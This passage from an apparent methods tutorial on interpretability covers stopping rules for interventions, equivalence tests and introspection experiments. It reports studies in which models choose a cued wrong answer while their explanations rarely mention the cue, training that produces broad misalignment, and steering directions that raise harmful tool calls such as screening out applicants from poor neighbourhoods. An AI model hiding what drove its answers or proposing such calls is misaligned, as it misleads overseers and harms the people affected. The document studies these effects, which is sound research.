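The easiest test, which needs no access to hidden states, is to change the variable in the input and see whether the behaviour changes. If replacing "The author" with "The authors" barely changes *m*, a hidden number variable has nothing to explain, and the researcher drops it, at least for this behaviour and this model.

The conclusion that a variable explains too little can be wrong if the input change has two effects that cancel. In the Mary-and-John task, *T* is near zero even though the model uses the order of the names. Reversing the names changes whether the repeated name came first or second, but it also changes which name is in each position, so the answer stays the same.

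The model also has to perform the task well enough for an effect to show. Shan (2026), in *A Pre-Specified Construction-Confirmation Test of Operation-Level Causal Transfer*, asked whether the hidden-state difference between two operations, such as "next" and "previous", carries over from numbers to letters in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. In a screen of 720 prompts, the model gave exactly the right output only 61% of the time, and only 11 of 36 groups of prompts passed. Shan therefore didn't run the planned interventions. The failed screen was a good reason to stop, but it gave no evidence about the hidden states. A redesigned experiment, with new inclusion rules for inputs and more controls, did reach the intervention stage, and one candidate passed it.

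Whole-state patching comes next. It takes one or two extra runs per pair and no training. If copying the source's entire hidden state leaves the verb unchanged, the researcher stops testing that site. The variable may still be elsewhere, or at several positions at once, as Hao and Linzen found in BERT. Later layers may also compensate for the change. Copying several positions together before giving up therefore helps. If the two prompts have the same length, copying *every* position at one layer should reproduce the source's next-token scores exactly, and any difference means the code has a bug.

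The effects of two parts of a state can also cancel. Suppose an interchange along *b* moves the output 0.4 of *T* towards the source's verb, and an interchange of everything except *b* moves it 0.4 of *T* away. Patching the whole state then has almost no effect, although *b* matters. But a dormant pathway produces the same pattern, so a researcher who wants to keep the site also needs evidence that later components normally use both parts.

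If whole-state patching works but the interchange along *b* does no better than its matched null, the researcher gives up *b*. If several methods of finding a direction or small subspace fail in this way, it is reasonable to give up the assumption that the encoding at this site is linear. The first step could be wrong because directions fitted to shuffled labels often lie close to the tested direction, so a correct direction may not clearly beat them. The second could be wrong because every method may have missed a linear encoding.

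Bonás, Almeida and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, looked for directions that make a model propose harmful tool calls (requests to run an outside program), such as one that filters out job applicants from poor neighbourhoods. In Llama-3.1-70B, a direction transferred from a smaller model raised the share of responses with a harmful call by 27.5 percentage points. A control direction from permuted labels, at the same layer and strength, raised it by 46.5 points, while random directions changed it by at most 1.6. Because the permuted-label control had a larger effect, the transferred direction's effect isn't evidence that it carries whatever distinguishes harmful calls from others, though it can still be useful for producing them.

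The same study illustrates another reason to give up a variable, which is that a simpler one explains the result equally well. When Bonás and colleagues relabelled the responses by whether they contained *any* tool call, the new directions had cosines of about 0.995 or higher with the originals in all three smaller models. "Calls a tool" describes such a direction more simply, and checking for it requires no judgement of harm.

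The two variables may, however, coincide only in this data. Every request used to derive these directions was harmful, so a tool call was likely to be harmful too. Harmless requests that a model can answer with or without a tool would help separate the variables. The study's test of ordinary tool use couldn't separate them, because every task in it required a tool, and Llama-3.1-8B already called a tool in 911 of 914 cases without intervention.

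One reason to stop is that the effect doesn't carry over to new inputs. This reason takes the most work to establish, since the test requires a finished intervention and fresh data. The researcher then narrows the claim, or gives up the variable if there is no way to state where the claim holds without looking at the results. In Shan's redesigned experiment, five candidates passed on the first set of data and only one passed again on the second, but the other four results don't show that an effect had disappeared. Two of the four never had a second test, because the model's answers on the new data weren't accurate enough. The other two had p-values of 0.003 and 0.011, which rose above 0.05 after a correction for 36 candidates.

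### Why a non-significant result is not enough

Most of these stop conditions are met when something has no effect, or no more effect than something else. A significance test can't establish that. Suppose an interchange along *b* has an average effect of 0.03 *T*, with a standard deviation of 0.5 *T* across pairs. With 50 pairs, the standard error is 0.5/√50, or 0.071 *T*, so the result is far from significant. But if the true effect were 0.15 *T*, an experiment of this size would give a significant result only 56% of the time. A nonsignificant result is therefore weak evidence that the effect is absent.

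The minimum detectable effect shows what an experiment could have found. At the usual 5% level, an estimate is significant if it lies at least 1.96 standard errors (SE) from zero. In one experiment out of five, the estimate will fall short of the true effect by more than 0.84 standard errors. To have an 80% chance of a significant result, the true effect must therefore be at least

$$\text{MDE} = (1.96 + 0.84)\times \text{SE} = 2.8 \times \text{SE}$$

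With a standard deviation of 0.5 *T*, the smallest effect the test can reliably detect is 0.20 *T* for 50 pairs and 0.07 *T* for 400. This calculation is most useful before the experiment, when a pilot can supply the standard deviation. A researcher who wants to detect effects of 0.10 *T* needs about 196 pairs, because (2.8 × 0.5/0.10)² = 196.

Large samples cause the opposite problem. With 10,000 pairs the standard error is 0.005 *T*, so an effect of 0.015 *T* would be highly significant even though it hardly matters. Ferrara (2026) notes in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* that in an experiment with more than 11,000 paired trials, even a trivial effect could produce an interval that excludes chance.

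### Two one-sided tests

Equivalence testing reverses the burden of proof. The researcher fixes a smallest effect of interest, δ, and assumes that the true effect is at least that large until the data rule it out. This takes two one-sided tests. One tries to reject the hypothesis that the effect is δ or more, and the other tries to reject the hypothesis that it is −δ or less. With an estimate *ê*, the test statistics are

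$$z_{\text{upper}} = \frac{\delta - \hat e}{\text{SE}}, \qquad z_{\text{lower}} = \frac{\hat e + \delta}{\text{SE}}$$

The effect counts as negligible if both test statistics exceed 1.645, the 5% critical value for a one-sided test. This happens exactly when the 90% confidence interval, *ê* ± 1.645 SE, lies between −δ and δ. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each test leaves 5% in one tail.

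The table applies this to the example, with a band of ±0.10 *T* and the same estimate of 0.03 *T* from a large and a small experiment:

| | 400 pairs | 50 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Standard error | 0.025 *T* | 0.071 *T* |
| Minimum detectable effect | 0.07 *T* | 0.20 *T* |
| Ordinary test against zero | p = 0.23 | p = 0.67 |
| 90% interval | −0.011 to 0.071 *T* | −0.086 to 0.146 *T* |
| Larger p-value of the two one-sided tests | 0.003 | 0.16 |
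| Conclusion | Negligible | Open |

Neither estimate differs significantly from zero, but only the large experiment shows that the effect is too small to matter. After the small experiment, the researcher should collect more pairs or report that the question is open.

The standard error is correct only if the pairs are independent. If the 400 pairs are eight variants of each of 50 sentences, and the variants of a sentence always behave alike, the experiment has only 50 independent results and the correct interval is the one in the right-hand column.

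The average can also be small because large effects cancel across pairs. If interchanges from singular to plural had an effect of 0.50 *T* and those from plural to singular −0.44 *T*, the average would be 0.03 *T* and the standard deviation about 0.47 *T*, much like the example. The researcher should therefore check each order separately and the spread of individual effects before calling *b* negligible.

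### Bands in studies from 2026

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) studies why training Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on bad advice in one area makes it misbehave on unrelated questions. One experiment tried to remove a component responsible for the general misbehaviour. If such a component could be separated out, removing it should have reduced misbehaviour much more than the model's ability to write a bad character on request. The difference between the two reductions was slightly in the opposite direction, with a 95% interval from −0.33 to 0.14 standard deviations. That interval lies inside the band of ±0.4 that Nadaf had fixed in advance.

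However, that calculation treated 195 test rows as independent, although they came from only 75 prompts. Nadaf counts prompts elsewhere in the paper, and by that count the interval extends beyond the band. Nadaf points this out and concludes only that the experiment failed to find a selective effect. Fixing a band in advance is much less useful if the unit of analysis is still undecided.

Ferrara avoided choosing a band. The study altered hidden states in open-weight models and asked the models whether anything had changed. It measured their answers by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen altered run gets a higher "yes" score than an unaltered one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5, and the models averaged 0.5007. Ferrara then calculated the tightest margin that the data could support:

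$$\delta_{\min} = |\hat e| + 1.645\,\text{SE}$$

The result was 0.0015, or 0.15 percentage points of AUROC. In the verb example, the same formula gives 0.071 *T* for 400 pairs and 0.146 *T* for 50, the far ends of the two 90% intervals. Readers can compare the margin with any effect they care about, and the researcher can't pick a convenient band. But deciding to stop still requires a threshold, which the formula doesn't provide.

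A tight margin also applies only to the outcome measured. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, one of the two models in these trials, always gave the same yes-or-no answer, so the AUROC for its answers was exactly 0.5. Constant answers like these also narrow the pooled interval. But the model's *confidence* in its answer distinguished altered from unaltered runs, with an AUROC of 0.647. Ferrara showed that the measurement could detect a positive result. A version of the same model trained to report such changes correctly classified all 100 altered and all 100 unaltered test runs.

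Zhang and Yang (2026) report similar bounds in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, which compares successive versions of language models that grade research proposals. Giving both versions the same facts changed the gap between their scores by 0.060 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from −0.039 to 0.158. They conclude that the data rule out effects of 0.143 or more, the upper limit of the 90% interval. They also give minimum detectable effects for their negative results and set the conditions for abandoning each stage before collecting that stage's scores.

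In *PRISM*, Bonás and colleagues compared directions based on a model's own responses with directions based on a compressed copy's responses. They found no significant differences and correctly say that this shows neither that one kind is better nor that the two are equivalent. After these results, a reviewer suggested a margin of ±7 percentage points, and Bonás and colleagues label the resulting analysis exploratory.

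That label is appropriate, but the 7-point margin for equivalence is also a problem when effects are small. In Qwen3.5-9B, both kinds of direction raised the rate of harmful calls by more than 76 points, so a 7-point difference is fairly small. In Ministral-3-8B, they raised it by only 6.3 and 6.9 points, so a direction with no effect could also count as equivalent to either.

### Justifying the band

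The choice of band needs a reason other than that the interval fits inside it, and the model's behaviour can provide one. If *T* is 6 logits, a band of 0.10 *T* is 0.6 logits. If the model chooses between two verbs and prefers "is" by 3 logits, losing 0.6 lowers the probability of "is" from about 95% to 92%, which is negligible for most purposes. But if the model prefers "is" by only 0.3 logits on the prompts of interest, the same loss makes it prefer the other verb, so the band is too wide.

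Another benchmark is the effect of irrelevant changes to the input. If replacing "author" with "tree" typically moves *m* by 0.08 *T*, a number direction with a smaller effect explains less than the choice of noun does. The researcher can use the building set to measure the effect of such changes before fixing the band.

Researchers can also set the band as a fraction of a known effect. Nadaf trained one model on bad advice from four areas at once and compared it with a model that merged four separate training runs. Training on the mixture raised the log-probability of misaligned answers by 12.6 natural-log units (nats) more than merging did, with an interval from 9.3 to 16.0. Before the run, Nadaf had set a threshold of 47.3 nats, which is 0.40 of the effect of training on a single area. The extra effect is real but small by this standard. Nadaf calls it reliably below the threshold in the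 main text, but writes in an appendix that the interval is too wide to establish this. The reported interval supports the main text.

Bands in standard deviations are harder to defend. In the verb example, ±0.4 standard deviations would be ±0.20 *T*. If the effect varied twice as much between pairs, the band would grow to ±0.40 *T*, even though larger effects would be no less important to the verb's behaviour. Nadaf warns that standardised effect sizes depend on the spread in this way, but the persona band uses the same kind of unit.

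For safety work, the average effect may be the wrong quantity to measure. An intervention that changes the output on 1% of inputs has a tiny average effect, but those inputs could be the ones that matter. The researcher should then set a limit on how often large changes occur, as well as a band for the average.

### The nuisance share

An effect can be well outside the band and still have little to do with the variable. The nuisance share measures how much of it the matched null reproduces:

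$$R = \frac{|e_{\text{null}}|}{|e_{\text{tested}}|}$$

In the earlier example, the tested effect is 0.60 *T* and the null effect is 0.15 *T*, so *R*, the null effect divided by the tested effect, is 0.25. Eftekharizadeh requires the upper end of the 95% interval for *R* to be below 0.50. At 0.50, a direction with no information about the variable produces half the tested effect.

Using the upper end of the interval prevents a small but poorly measured share from passing. The interval is calculated by drawing the prompt pairs at random with replacement, recalculating *both* effects on the same draw, and repeating this thousands of times. For a share of 0.25, the interval might run from 0.16 to 0.36 with many pairs, which passes, but from 0.02 to 0.71 with 20 pairs, which fails. The second result means only that the experiment can't rule out that the effect is mostly nuisance.

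*R* is not interpretable when the tested effect cannot be distinguished from zero, because the ratio then divides by a number close to zero. If the null effect is 0.02 *T*, a tested effect of 0.03 *T* gives a share of 0.67, while one of 0.005 *T* gives a share of 4. A slightly different set of prompts could change one result into the other. Saying that a direction failed both because its effect was unclear and because its nuisance share was large would also count the same fact twice. Eftekharizadeh therefore first checks that the interval for the tested effect excludes zero, and Nadaf reports a ratio only when the interval for its denominator excludes zero.

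Eftekharizadeh's rule also requires the interval for the *null's* effect to lie within ±0.10, on a scale where 1 is the effect of changing the input. This checks only the null, so it can't show that the tested effect is negligible. It is also easy to pass if every effect in the experiment is far below 0.10, as most were in the cue study.

The share and the difference can lead to different verdicts. Shan's successful candidate moved the output 0.554 of the way to the predicted answer, while a control that transferred the wrong operation moved it 0.287 of the way. The difference is 0.267, with an interval from 0.193 to 0.339, so the candidate clearly beat the control and passed Shan's test. But the nuisance share, the control's movement divided by the candidate's, is about 0.52, which would fail a limit of 0.50. Between numbers and letters, the share was 0.38 in one direction and 0.69 in the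 other.

The right rule depends on the claim. The difference shows that the operation contributes to the effect, but not that it accounts for most of it. The control may also have been too strict, because a wrong transfer can contain part of the right one. For instance, both may move the state away from "next", and that shared part isn't nuisance. Shan says the evidence doesn't show that the specific operation accounts for the whole effect, which seems right.

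### Looking at the data early

Checking intervention results as they come in and stopping once they look clear can save a lot of compute on large models, but it raises the error rate. If a researcher tests at the 5% level after each fifth of the data and stops at the first significant result, a true effect of zero will look significant about 14% of the time. With ten checks, the rate is about 19%. Repeatedly checking whether an interval fits inside the band has the same problem, because each check is another chance to call an effect negligible when it isn't.

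The simplest remedy is to fix the number of looks at the data in advance and divide the error rate equally among them. With five looks, each one-sided test uses 1% instead of 5%, and the critical value rises from 1.645 to 2.33. At 400 pairs, the interval in the example is then −0.028 to 0.088 *T*, still inside the band. Other schemes require very strong evidence at early looks and keep the final test close to an ordinary one.

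Stopping for futility means ending an experiment because it can no longer succeed. Suppose the claim predicts an average effect of at least 0.50 *T*, and the first 100 of 400 pairs average 0.10 *T*. The other 300 would have to average 0.63 *T* to bring the overall average up to 0.50 *T*. If the true effect were 0.50 *T*, an average that high would be 4.6 standard errors above expectation, so there is no point in continuing.

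This ends the test of that prediction, but it doesn't show that the effect is negligible. After 100 pairs the ordinary 90% interval runs from 0.02 to 0.18 *T*, which extends beyond the band. A futility rule can't increase the number of false successes, but one that stops too early will end some experiments that would have succeeded. Results from experiments that stop this way also tend to underestimate the effect, because early results that are low by chance make stopping more likely.

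A Bayesian analysis starts from a prior distribution over possible effects and updates it with the data. With a flat prior and the numbers above, the probability that the true effect lies within ±0.10 *T* is 99.7% after 400 pairs and 81% after 50. A researcher could decide in advance to stop when this probability exceeds 95% or falls below 5%. Checking the results often doesn't change how one calculates this probability, but it can change how often the rule leads to a wrong decision, so the rule is worth simulating before use.

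Another option is to stop when the estimate is precise enough, whatever its value. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026, UK AI Security Institute) proposes this for benchmarks. Testing ends when the credible interval, the range that contains the true value with a chosen probability, is narrower than a fixed width. In nine trials, each with about 2,000 planned measurements, the method skipped between 57% and 97% of the measurements and changed the scores by an average of 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1. The rule also suits interventions. In the verb example, a 90% interval narrower than 0.10 *T* takes about 271 pairs.

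When successes are rare, a precision rule may end testing before the first one, because the interval for the success rate is narrow and close to zero if the intervention has flipped no answers so far. Pilditch therefore multiplies the interval's width by five when the estimated rate is below 1%. The prompts also have to come in random order. If all the simple sentences came first, the experiment might stop before it reached any with a second noun.

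### Limiting the search

A researcher who can always try another site never has to conclude that the variable explains too little. The researcher should therefore decide at the start how many sites and methods to test. For example, three layers, two token positions and two ways of finding a direction make 12 tests. Some of these may succeed by chance, so the p-values need to be corrected for the number of tests. Holm's method multiplies the smallest p-value by 12, the next by 11 and so on, and stops at the first product above 0.05.

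Shan fixed 36 candidates in advance and kept all of them in the correction. Shan assigned a p-value of 1 to candidates that the model's errors made untestable. This prevents a researcher from weakening the correction after learning which candidates are testable. The successful candidate had the second-smallest p-value, 0.000198, which the correction multiplied by 35 to give 0.0069. Two others passed only on the second data set, and Shan didn't count them as successes.

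Concluding that the effect is negligible at *all* the sites requires no such correction, because all 12 intervals must fit inside the band. The researcher should then copy the states at all six sites together, in case each one serves as a backup for the others. If that has no effect either, the researcher should give up the variable and can report that no effect above 0.10 *T* appeared at these six sites with these two methods.

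A thirteenth test is legitimate only as a new study with new test data. As Eftekharizadeh argues, trying methods until one succeeds is a search, and that success is not evidence.

### Verdicts

The table assumes a band of ±0.10 *T*, a limit of 0.50 on the nuisance share, and a predicted effect of at least 0.50 *T* beyond the matched null. The intervals are illustrative.

| Verdict | Result | What to do |
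|---|---|---|
| Unresolved | An interval crosses a limit between two verdicts, such as a tested effect of −0.09 to 0.15 *T* | Collect more pairs, or stop and report the question as open; don't interpret the nuisance share if the interval includes zero |
| Negligible | The 90% interval for the tested effect lies inside the band, such as −0.01 to 0.07 *T* | Check for backups and cancelling effects, then give up the direction, or the site if the test copied the whole state |
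| Unspecific | The tested effect is clear, such as 0.55 to 0.65 *T*, but the upper bound on the nuisance share is 0.50 or more | Don't attribute the effect to number; give up the direction unless the null overlaps with it |
| Specific but small | The nuisance share passes, and the effect beyond the null is clearly above zero but below 0.50 *T*, such as 0.18 to 0.28 *T* | Keep number as one contributor and look for the rest of the effect elsewhere |
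| Contradicted | The effect lies outside the band in the wrong direction, or the verb follows the second noun on pairs where the hypotheses disagree | Give up the claim as stated and test any replacement on new pairs |
| Supported | The nuisance share passes, the effect beyond the null is clearly above 0.50 *T*, such as 0.52 to 0.60 *T*, and it holds on new inputs that separate the rival hypotheses | Keep the claim for the range of inputs tested |

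## Two claims taken through the tests

Several of the controls above come from Eftekharizadeh's study of how models explain their answers. The study also tests one claim, from written protocol to verdict. The claim is that when a cue in the prompt has changed a model's answer, the computation that produces the model's explanation uses that cue.

### A cue that changes the answer

The study used 2,116 multiple-choice questions. Each began with the sentence "A domain expert reviewing this question concluded that the answer is (X)", where X was always a wrong option. This cue raised Qwen3-1.7B's rate of choosing X by 68.3 percentage points, from about 22%. The increase was 65.0 points in Qwen3-8B and 63.8 in Llama-3.2-3B. The models then had to complete "Why did you choose (X)? Because". The expert was mentioned in only 1.75% of explanations from Qwen3-1.7B, 6.43% from Qwen3-8B and 0.43% from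 Llama-3.2-3B.

Either the computation that produces the explanation doesn't use the cue, or it uses the cue but the explanation doesn't mention it. The text looks the same in both cases, so Eftekharizadeh intervened on the hidden states. If the claim is true, editing a state to carry another wrong option, X′, should move the explanation towards what the model would write if the expert had named X′. The prompt always presented X as the model's answer, so an edit could change only the explanation.

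The main measure compares the model's probabilities for the first word of the explanation. Call them *p* with the original cue, *q* when the cue names X′, and *p*\* after the edit. The effect is

$$\Delta = \frac{(p^* - p)\cdot u}{(q - p)\cdot u}, \qquad u = \log q - \log p$$

so Δ is 1 if the edit does as much as changing the cue. Suppose only two first words are possible, and changing the cue lowers the probability of one of them from 0.70 to 0.50. If the edit lowers it to 0.65, Δ is 0.05/0.20, or 0.25.

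Eftekharizadeh set aside 202 questions for building the methods, 298 for selection and 1,616 for the final test. The final test used between 200 and 500 questions for each model. Eftekharizadeh analysed it once, with three random versions of each null.

### Three kinds of evidence

One kind of evidence is that a few components account for most of an effect. In earlier work with a different cue, 24 of Qwen3-1.7B's 476 components recovered 91% of the cue's effect on the answer, 2.85 times as much as random components of the same kinds from the same layers. For the cue's effect on the explanation, the ratio was 2.42, which looks almost as good.

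The control was a check on separate questions, where the ratio and the effect's size in standard deviations both had to reach 2, but they came to only 1.85 and 0.57. Eftekharizadeh also rescored the answer's components over the whole text instead of at one position. The ratio fell from 2.85 to 1.28, and a single random component reproduced 104% of the effect. The method could therefore miss even a pathway known to exist. Changing the cue also barely altered the explanation's first word to begin with, and when the signal is that weak, components that matter for any fluent text can seem to carry the cue.

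The second kind of evidence came from copying states from the answering run into the explaining run, which had no detectable specific effect once the token positions were right. The test used 40 questions in one model, and its interval doesn't rule out a specific effect of about 2% of the cue's. Paraphrasing the cue while naming the same option had a larger effect, shifting the measure by about 4.5 times the smallest effect the experiment could detect.

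The third kind was a direction that recovers the cue. Eftekharizadeh first tried a single direction for all questions, but one question contributed 84% of the average, and the direction failed on held-out data. The cue can name any of up to seven options, so "which option" has no single axis. The replacement gives each option *c* its own vector, β<sub>c</sub>, and fits these vectors to the differences between states:

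$$h(X') - h(X) = \beta_{X'} - \beta_X + \text{noise}$$

The direction for a new question is β<sub>X′</sub> − β<sub>X</sub>, scaled to unit length. On held-out questions, these vectors explained about 95% of the squared length of the differences (R² of 0.94 to 0.97). Eftekharizadeh used the last token before the answer and the layer with the highest R², which was layer 2 or 3. The test was to erase the component along this direction, or to replace it with its value from the run in which the cue named X′.

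### Two gates and four models

The decision rule from the previous section requires a clear tested effect, a nuisance share that passes the limit of 0.50 (Gate A), and a null effect within ±0.10 (Gate B). Each model had 12 comparisons, which combined two operations (erasure and interchange), two nulls (shuffled labels and covariance-matched random directions), and three random versions of each null.

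Eftekharizadeh later added a fourth model, Llama-3.2-1B, in which the cue raised the rate of choosing X by only 29.7 points. The table gives effects as percentages of the effect of changing the cue, with 95% intervals:

| Model | Erasure | Interchange | Gate A passed | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.00 (−0.29 to 0.30) | −0.02 (−0.07 to 0.03) | 0 of 12 | No clear effect |
| Qwen3-8B | −0.001 (−0.015 to 0.013) | 0.012 (0.001 to 0.022) | 2 of 12 | Clear on interchange, but tiny; fails |
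| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.28 (0.22 to 0.35) | 0.00 (−0.03 to 0.03) | 1 of 12 | Clear on erasure, but not specific; fails |
| Llama-3.2-1B | −0.06 (−0.13 to 0.01) | 0.047 (0.020 to 0.075) | 6 of 12 | Passes on interchange |

Gate B passed in all 48 comparisons, so it didn't help to separate the models.

Llama-3.2-3B is the most instructive failure because directions fitted the same way to shuffled labels reproduced 61 to 76% of its direction's effect. Edit size can't explain this, since the shuffled edits were typically 0.83 to 1.04 times as large as the tested ones. Without the shuffled-label test, a researcher would have reported a specific effect. The direction had an R² of 0.95 and the largest effect in the study, and it beat the covariance-matched direction in all three random versions.

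However, the shuffled control may have been too strict. With an R² of 0.95, nearly all of the difference between two cued states lies in the space spanned by the option vectors, which has at most six dimensions for seven options. A direction fitted to shuffled labels is still a combination of those differences, so it should lie mostly in the same space, and erasing it could remove real information about the cue. Luo and colleagues' shuffled directions similarly overlapped with the one they tested. Here, the tested direction also had a clearly larger effect than the shuffled one in two of the three versions. The cosines between the two directions would help show how much of the 61 to 76% is nuisance.

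This model's result also shows a gap in the decision rule. In one version, its erasure met every condition against the covariance-matched direction, yet the model was marked as a "fail". That is correct only if a model must pass against both nulls, a reasonable requirement that the published rule doesn't state.

Llama-3.2-1B passed against both nulls in all three versions. But the interchange along the tested direction changed the state about three times as much as the one along the shuffled direction, and about twelve times as much as the one along the covariance-matched direction. The shuffled direction's nuisance share was between 0.16 and 0.23. If effects grow in proportion to the size of the edit, edits of equal size would have given shares of roughly 0.4 to 0.6, some below the limit and some above it. Eftekharizadeh reports the pass and the imbalance together and didn't change the rule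 afterwards.

Results from the same model justify using a third set of questions. Erasure had an effect of 0.18% on the selection set, with an interval from 0.03% to 0.35%, but the effect on the test set was −0.06%, with an interval that included zero.

### "Not established" rather than "absent"

Eftekharizadeh concludes that the study doesn't establish that explanations use the cue, without claiming that they don't. One could draw a stronger conclusion about the tested direction, because every interval in the table lies far inside the ±10% band from the previous section. By that standard, the direction's effect at this site is negligible in all four models, including the one that passed.

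We can still conclude little from this about the explanation as a whole. The edit changed one direction at one token position, but the sentence about the expert remained in the prompt, where later tokens could attend to it directly. Choosing the layer by R² also favours early layers, where the cue is easiest to recover because the network has hardly processed it. The explanation might depend on the cue at several positions together, or on a later, nonlinear form of it. Patching in the whole state from the run with the other cue would have shown how much of the cue's influence passes through this site.

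The generated text couldn't settle the question either. In Qwen3-1.7B, 1,126 of 1,164 measured effects on the wording were exactly zero because the edits were too small to change the model's most likely words. Eftekharizadeh didn't make the edits stronger, since doing so until the text changed would have meant searching for an effect.

A more serious weakness is that the contrast changes both which option the expert chose and whether the expert agrees with the answer under discussion. That answer is always X, so the expert agrees with it when the cue names X and disagrees when the cue names X′. An effect could therefore come from a variable for "the expert disagrees with this answer" that carries no information about which option the expert chose. Eftekharizadeh acknowledges that the design can't separate the two.

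Questions with at least three wrong options would allow a better contrast. If the stated answer stays at X and the expert's cue changes from Y to Z, the expert disagrees both times and only the named option changes. Keeping the cue at Y and changing the stated answer from X to Y would change the expert from disagreeing to agreeing.

The fixed answer is also a problem because, when a model had resisted the cue, it had to justify an answer it hadn't chosen. Llama-3.2-1B, the only model that passed, resisted the cue on 1,005 of the 2,116 questions, so nearly half of its explanations may not have been about a choice it had made.

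### Noticing an injected concept

The cue study puts a cause in the prompt, while a related group of experiments puts one directly into the hidden states and tests whether the model can report it. Jack Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, introduced this method in 2025 in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*.

To inject a concept such as bread, a researcher takes the difference between the model's hidden states on text about bread and on neutral text, then steers with it while the model processes a prompt. In the prompt, the researcher explains that "thoughts" may be artificially injected and asks whether the model detects one and, if so, what it is about. On control trials, the researcher injects nothing.

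*LLMs show a "highly unreliable" capacity to describe their own internal processes* reports that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 did best, but named the injected concept in only about 20% of trials. When asked whether it was experiencing anything unusual, Opus 4.1 succeeded 42% of the time. The effect disappeared when the concept was injected at too early or too late a layer. Space Daily's *Researchers slipped a single word, 'bread', directly into an AI model's own neural activations* (2026) reports no false alarms in 100 control trials, so the true false-alarm rate is below about 4% with 95% confidence.

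Lindsey emphasises that in successful trials, the model reported an injected thought *before* the concept had affected its text in a way that could have revealed it. The model therefore can't have inferred the injection by reading its own output. Lindsey also warns that the model may have made up the rest of its description.

We know the hidden state contains "bread", because the researcher put it there. The tests need to establish whether the model registers that something unusual has happened inside it, and whether this is why it answers "yes".

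### A general push towards "yes"

The injection might make the model more likely to answer "yes" to any question. Suppose the logit for "yes" is normally 4 below the logit for "no", so the model answers "yes" 1.8% of the time. If any injection raises the "yes" logit by 2.6, whatever the question, the rate becomes 20%. The experiment would then show a 20% detection rate with hardly any false alarms, although the model had detected nothing. Control trials can't reveal this, because they have no injection to raise the "yes" logit.

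If the injected vector makes both "yes" and "bread" more likely, that can be enough to produce "Yes, about bread". The timing doesn't rule this out either, since the vector can make "yes" more likely from the first word.

The right control is to make the same injection but ask a question unrelated to introspection. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) ran this control on Llama-3.1-8B, at eight layers and five injection strengths, with questions such as "Can humans breathe underwater?" The injection's general push toward "yes" accounted for the entire increase in "yes" answers to the introspection question. *Introspection or entropy* used a similar test and concludes that current open models don't meet its criteria for introspection. *Introspection Fine-Tuning* notes that the problem may not arise in larger models such as Claude Opus 4.

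The comparison has to use logits rather than answers. If "yes" starts 10 logits below "no" on the factual question, the same shift of 2.6 logits leaves the probability of "yes" below 0.1%, and the model would appear unaffected judging by its answers alone.

Even factual questions may miss the effects of a narrower intervention. *As a Language Model* (Maczan, 2026) studied disclaimers such as "I'm just an AI" in eight open models. When the prompt used the chat template, the formatting that marks who is speaking, disclaimers became more common and phrases like "I feel" became rarer. In three of the models, Maczan found a direction that controls the disclaimers, and a random direction of the same size had little effect.

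If an injection happened to weaken a model's trained denials of having thoughts, the model would be more willing to say "yes" to questions about its inner life, but not to questions about breathing underwater. The control questions should therefore include some about the model itself whose correct answer is "no", such as whether someone has just deleted one of its thoughts. The trained denials could also hide a real ability to detect injected thoughts, because the model might deny having them.

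### Noticing that something is odd

A model might also respond to anything unusual, whether it is a change to its hidden states or a strange prompt. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, tested this by altering the input instead of the hidden states. Models couldn't reliably distinguish the two kinds of change, which suggests that they detect anomalies in general.

Singh and colleagues hold that a test of introspection must meet two conditions. The model must need access to its own states to answer correctly, so the input alone can't be enough. The test must also distinguish a report about a state from a direct effect of that state. They found that another kind of experiment, in which models predict labels derived from their own hidden states, fails the first condition because classifiers that saw only the input did just as well.

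A related account is "probability matching". An ordinary prompt may look improbable to the model when "bread" is injected, and the model could infer from the mismatch that something is wrong. Lederman and Mahowald investigated this in open models, as Macar, Yang and colleagues note in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026).

If a model detects only that something is odd, it should often fail to identify what was injected. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) supports this for Llama and Qwen models, which could detect an injection without reliably identifying the concept. This weakens the claim that models can identify an injected thought, but they may still be able to detect one.

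The detection rates in that study also exclude garbled and off-topic replies, which become more common as the injection gets stronger. Suppose 60 of 100 replies are excluded and 20 of the other 40 report an injection. The detection rate is then 50% among the included replies but 20% across all trials. Readers need both figures because the injection affects how many replies are excluded.

### The Eleos review and the case for introspection

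In December 2026, Derek Shiller of Eleos AI, which researches the possible welfare of AI systems, reviewed a year of this work. In *LLM Introspection* (2026), Shiller repeated existing experiments on a wide range of models, examined how accurate reports relate to trained denials of having mental states, and tested how much could be explained without introspection.

Shiller calls the results "fairly messy" and concludes that other factors can explain much of what looks like introspection, which generally weakens the case for it. This doesn't show that models can't introspect. The conclusion assumes that we shouldn't expect current training to produce introspection by default, and Shiller says definitive answers are still out of reach.

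How much a rival explanation accounts for seems to depend on the model and the prompt. The push towards "yes" explains all the results in Llama-3.1-8B, but *Latent Introspection* (2026) has results from a Qwen model that are harder to explain this way. The researchers stopped the injection before asking about it, so it could affect the answer only through information stored from earlier tokens. With the standard prompt, the injection had almost no effect. When the prompt explained how a model might access such information, the model reported 39.9% of injections, with a false-alarm rate of 0.8%.

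The researchers also report that the effect was specific compared with control questions. When they replaced the explanation with a vague, poetic text, the model said "yes" 47% of the time without an injection and less often with one. If injections always pushed the model towards "yes", that rate would have risen. But the direction of the effect depends on the surrounding text, which also casts some doubt on the claim that the model detects injections.

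Macar and colleagues most directly address the simple rival explanations. They found moderate detection rates with no false alarms across varied prompts, and report that no single linear confound explains these results. Detection was strongest when the model answered as its trained assistant character, which suggests that it depends largely on training after the initial text-prediction stage. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* also relays an argument that detection is harder to explain away than naming the concept, because injecting "bread" could easily make the model say "bread" but would not obviously lead it to the idea of an injection. That seems right, although an injection that made the model more likely to say "yes" to any question could also make it report an injection without having that idea.

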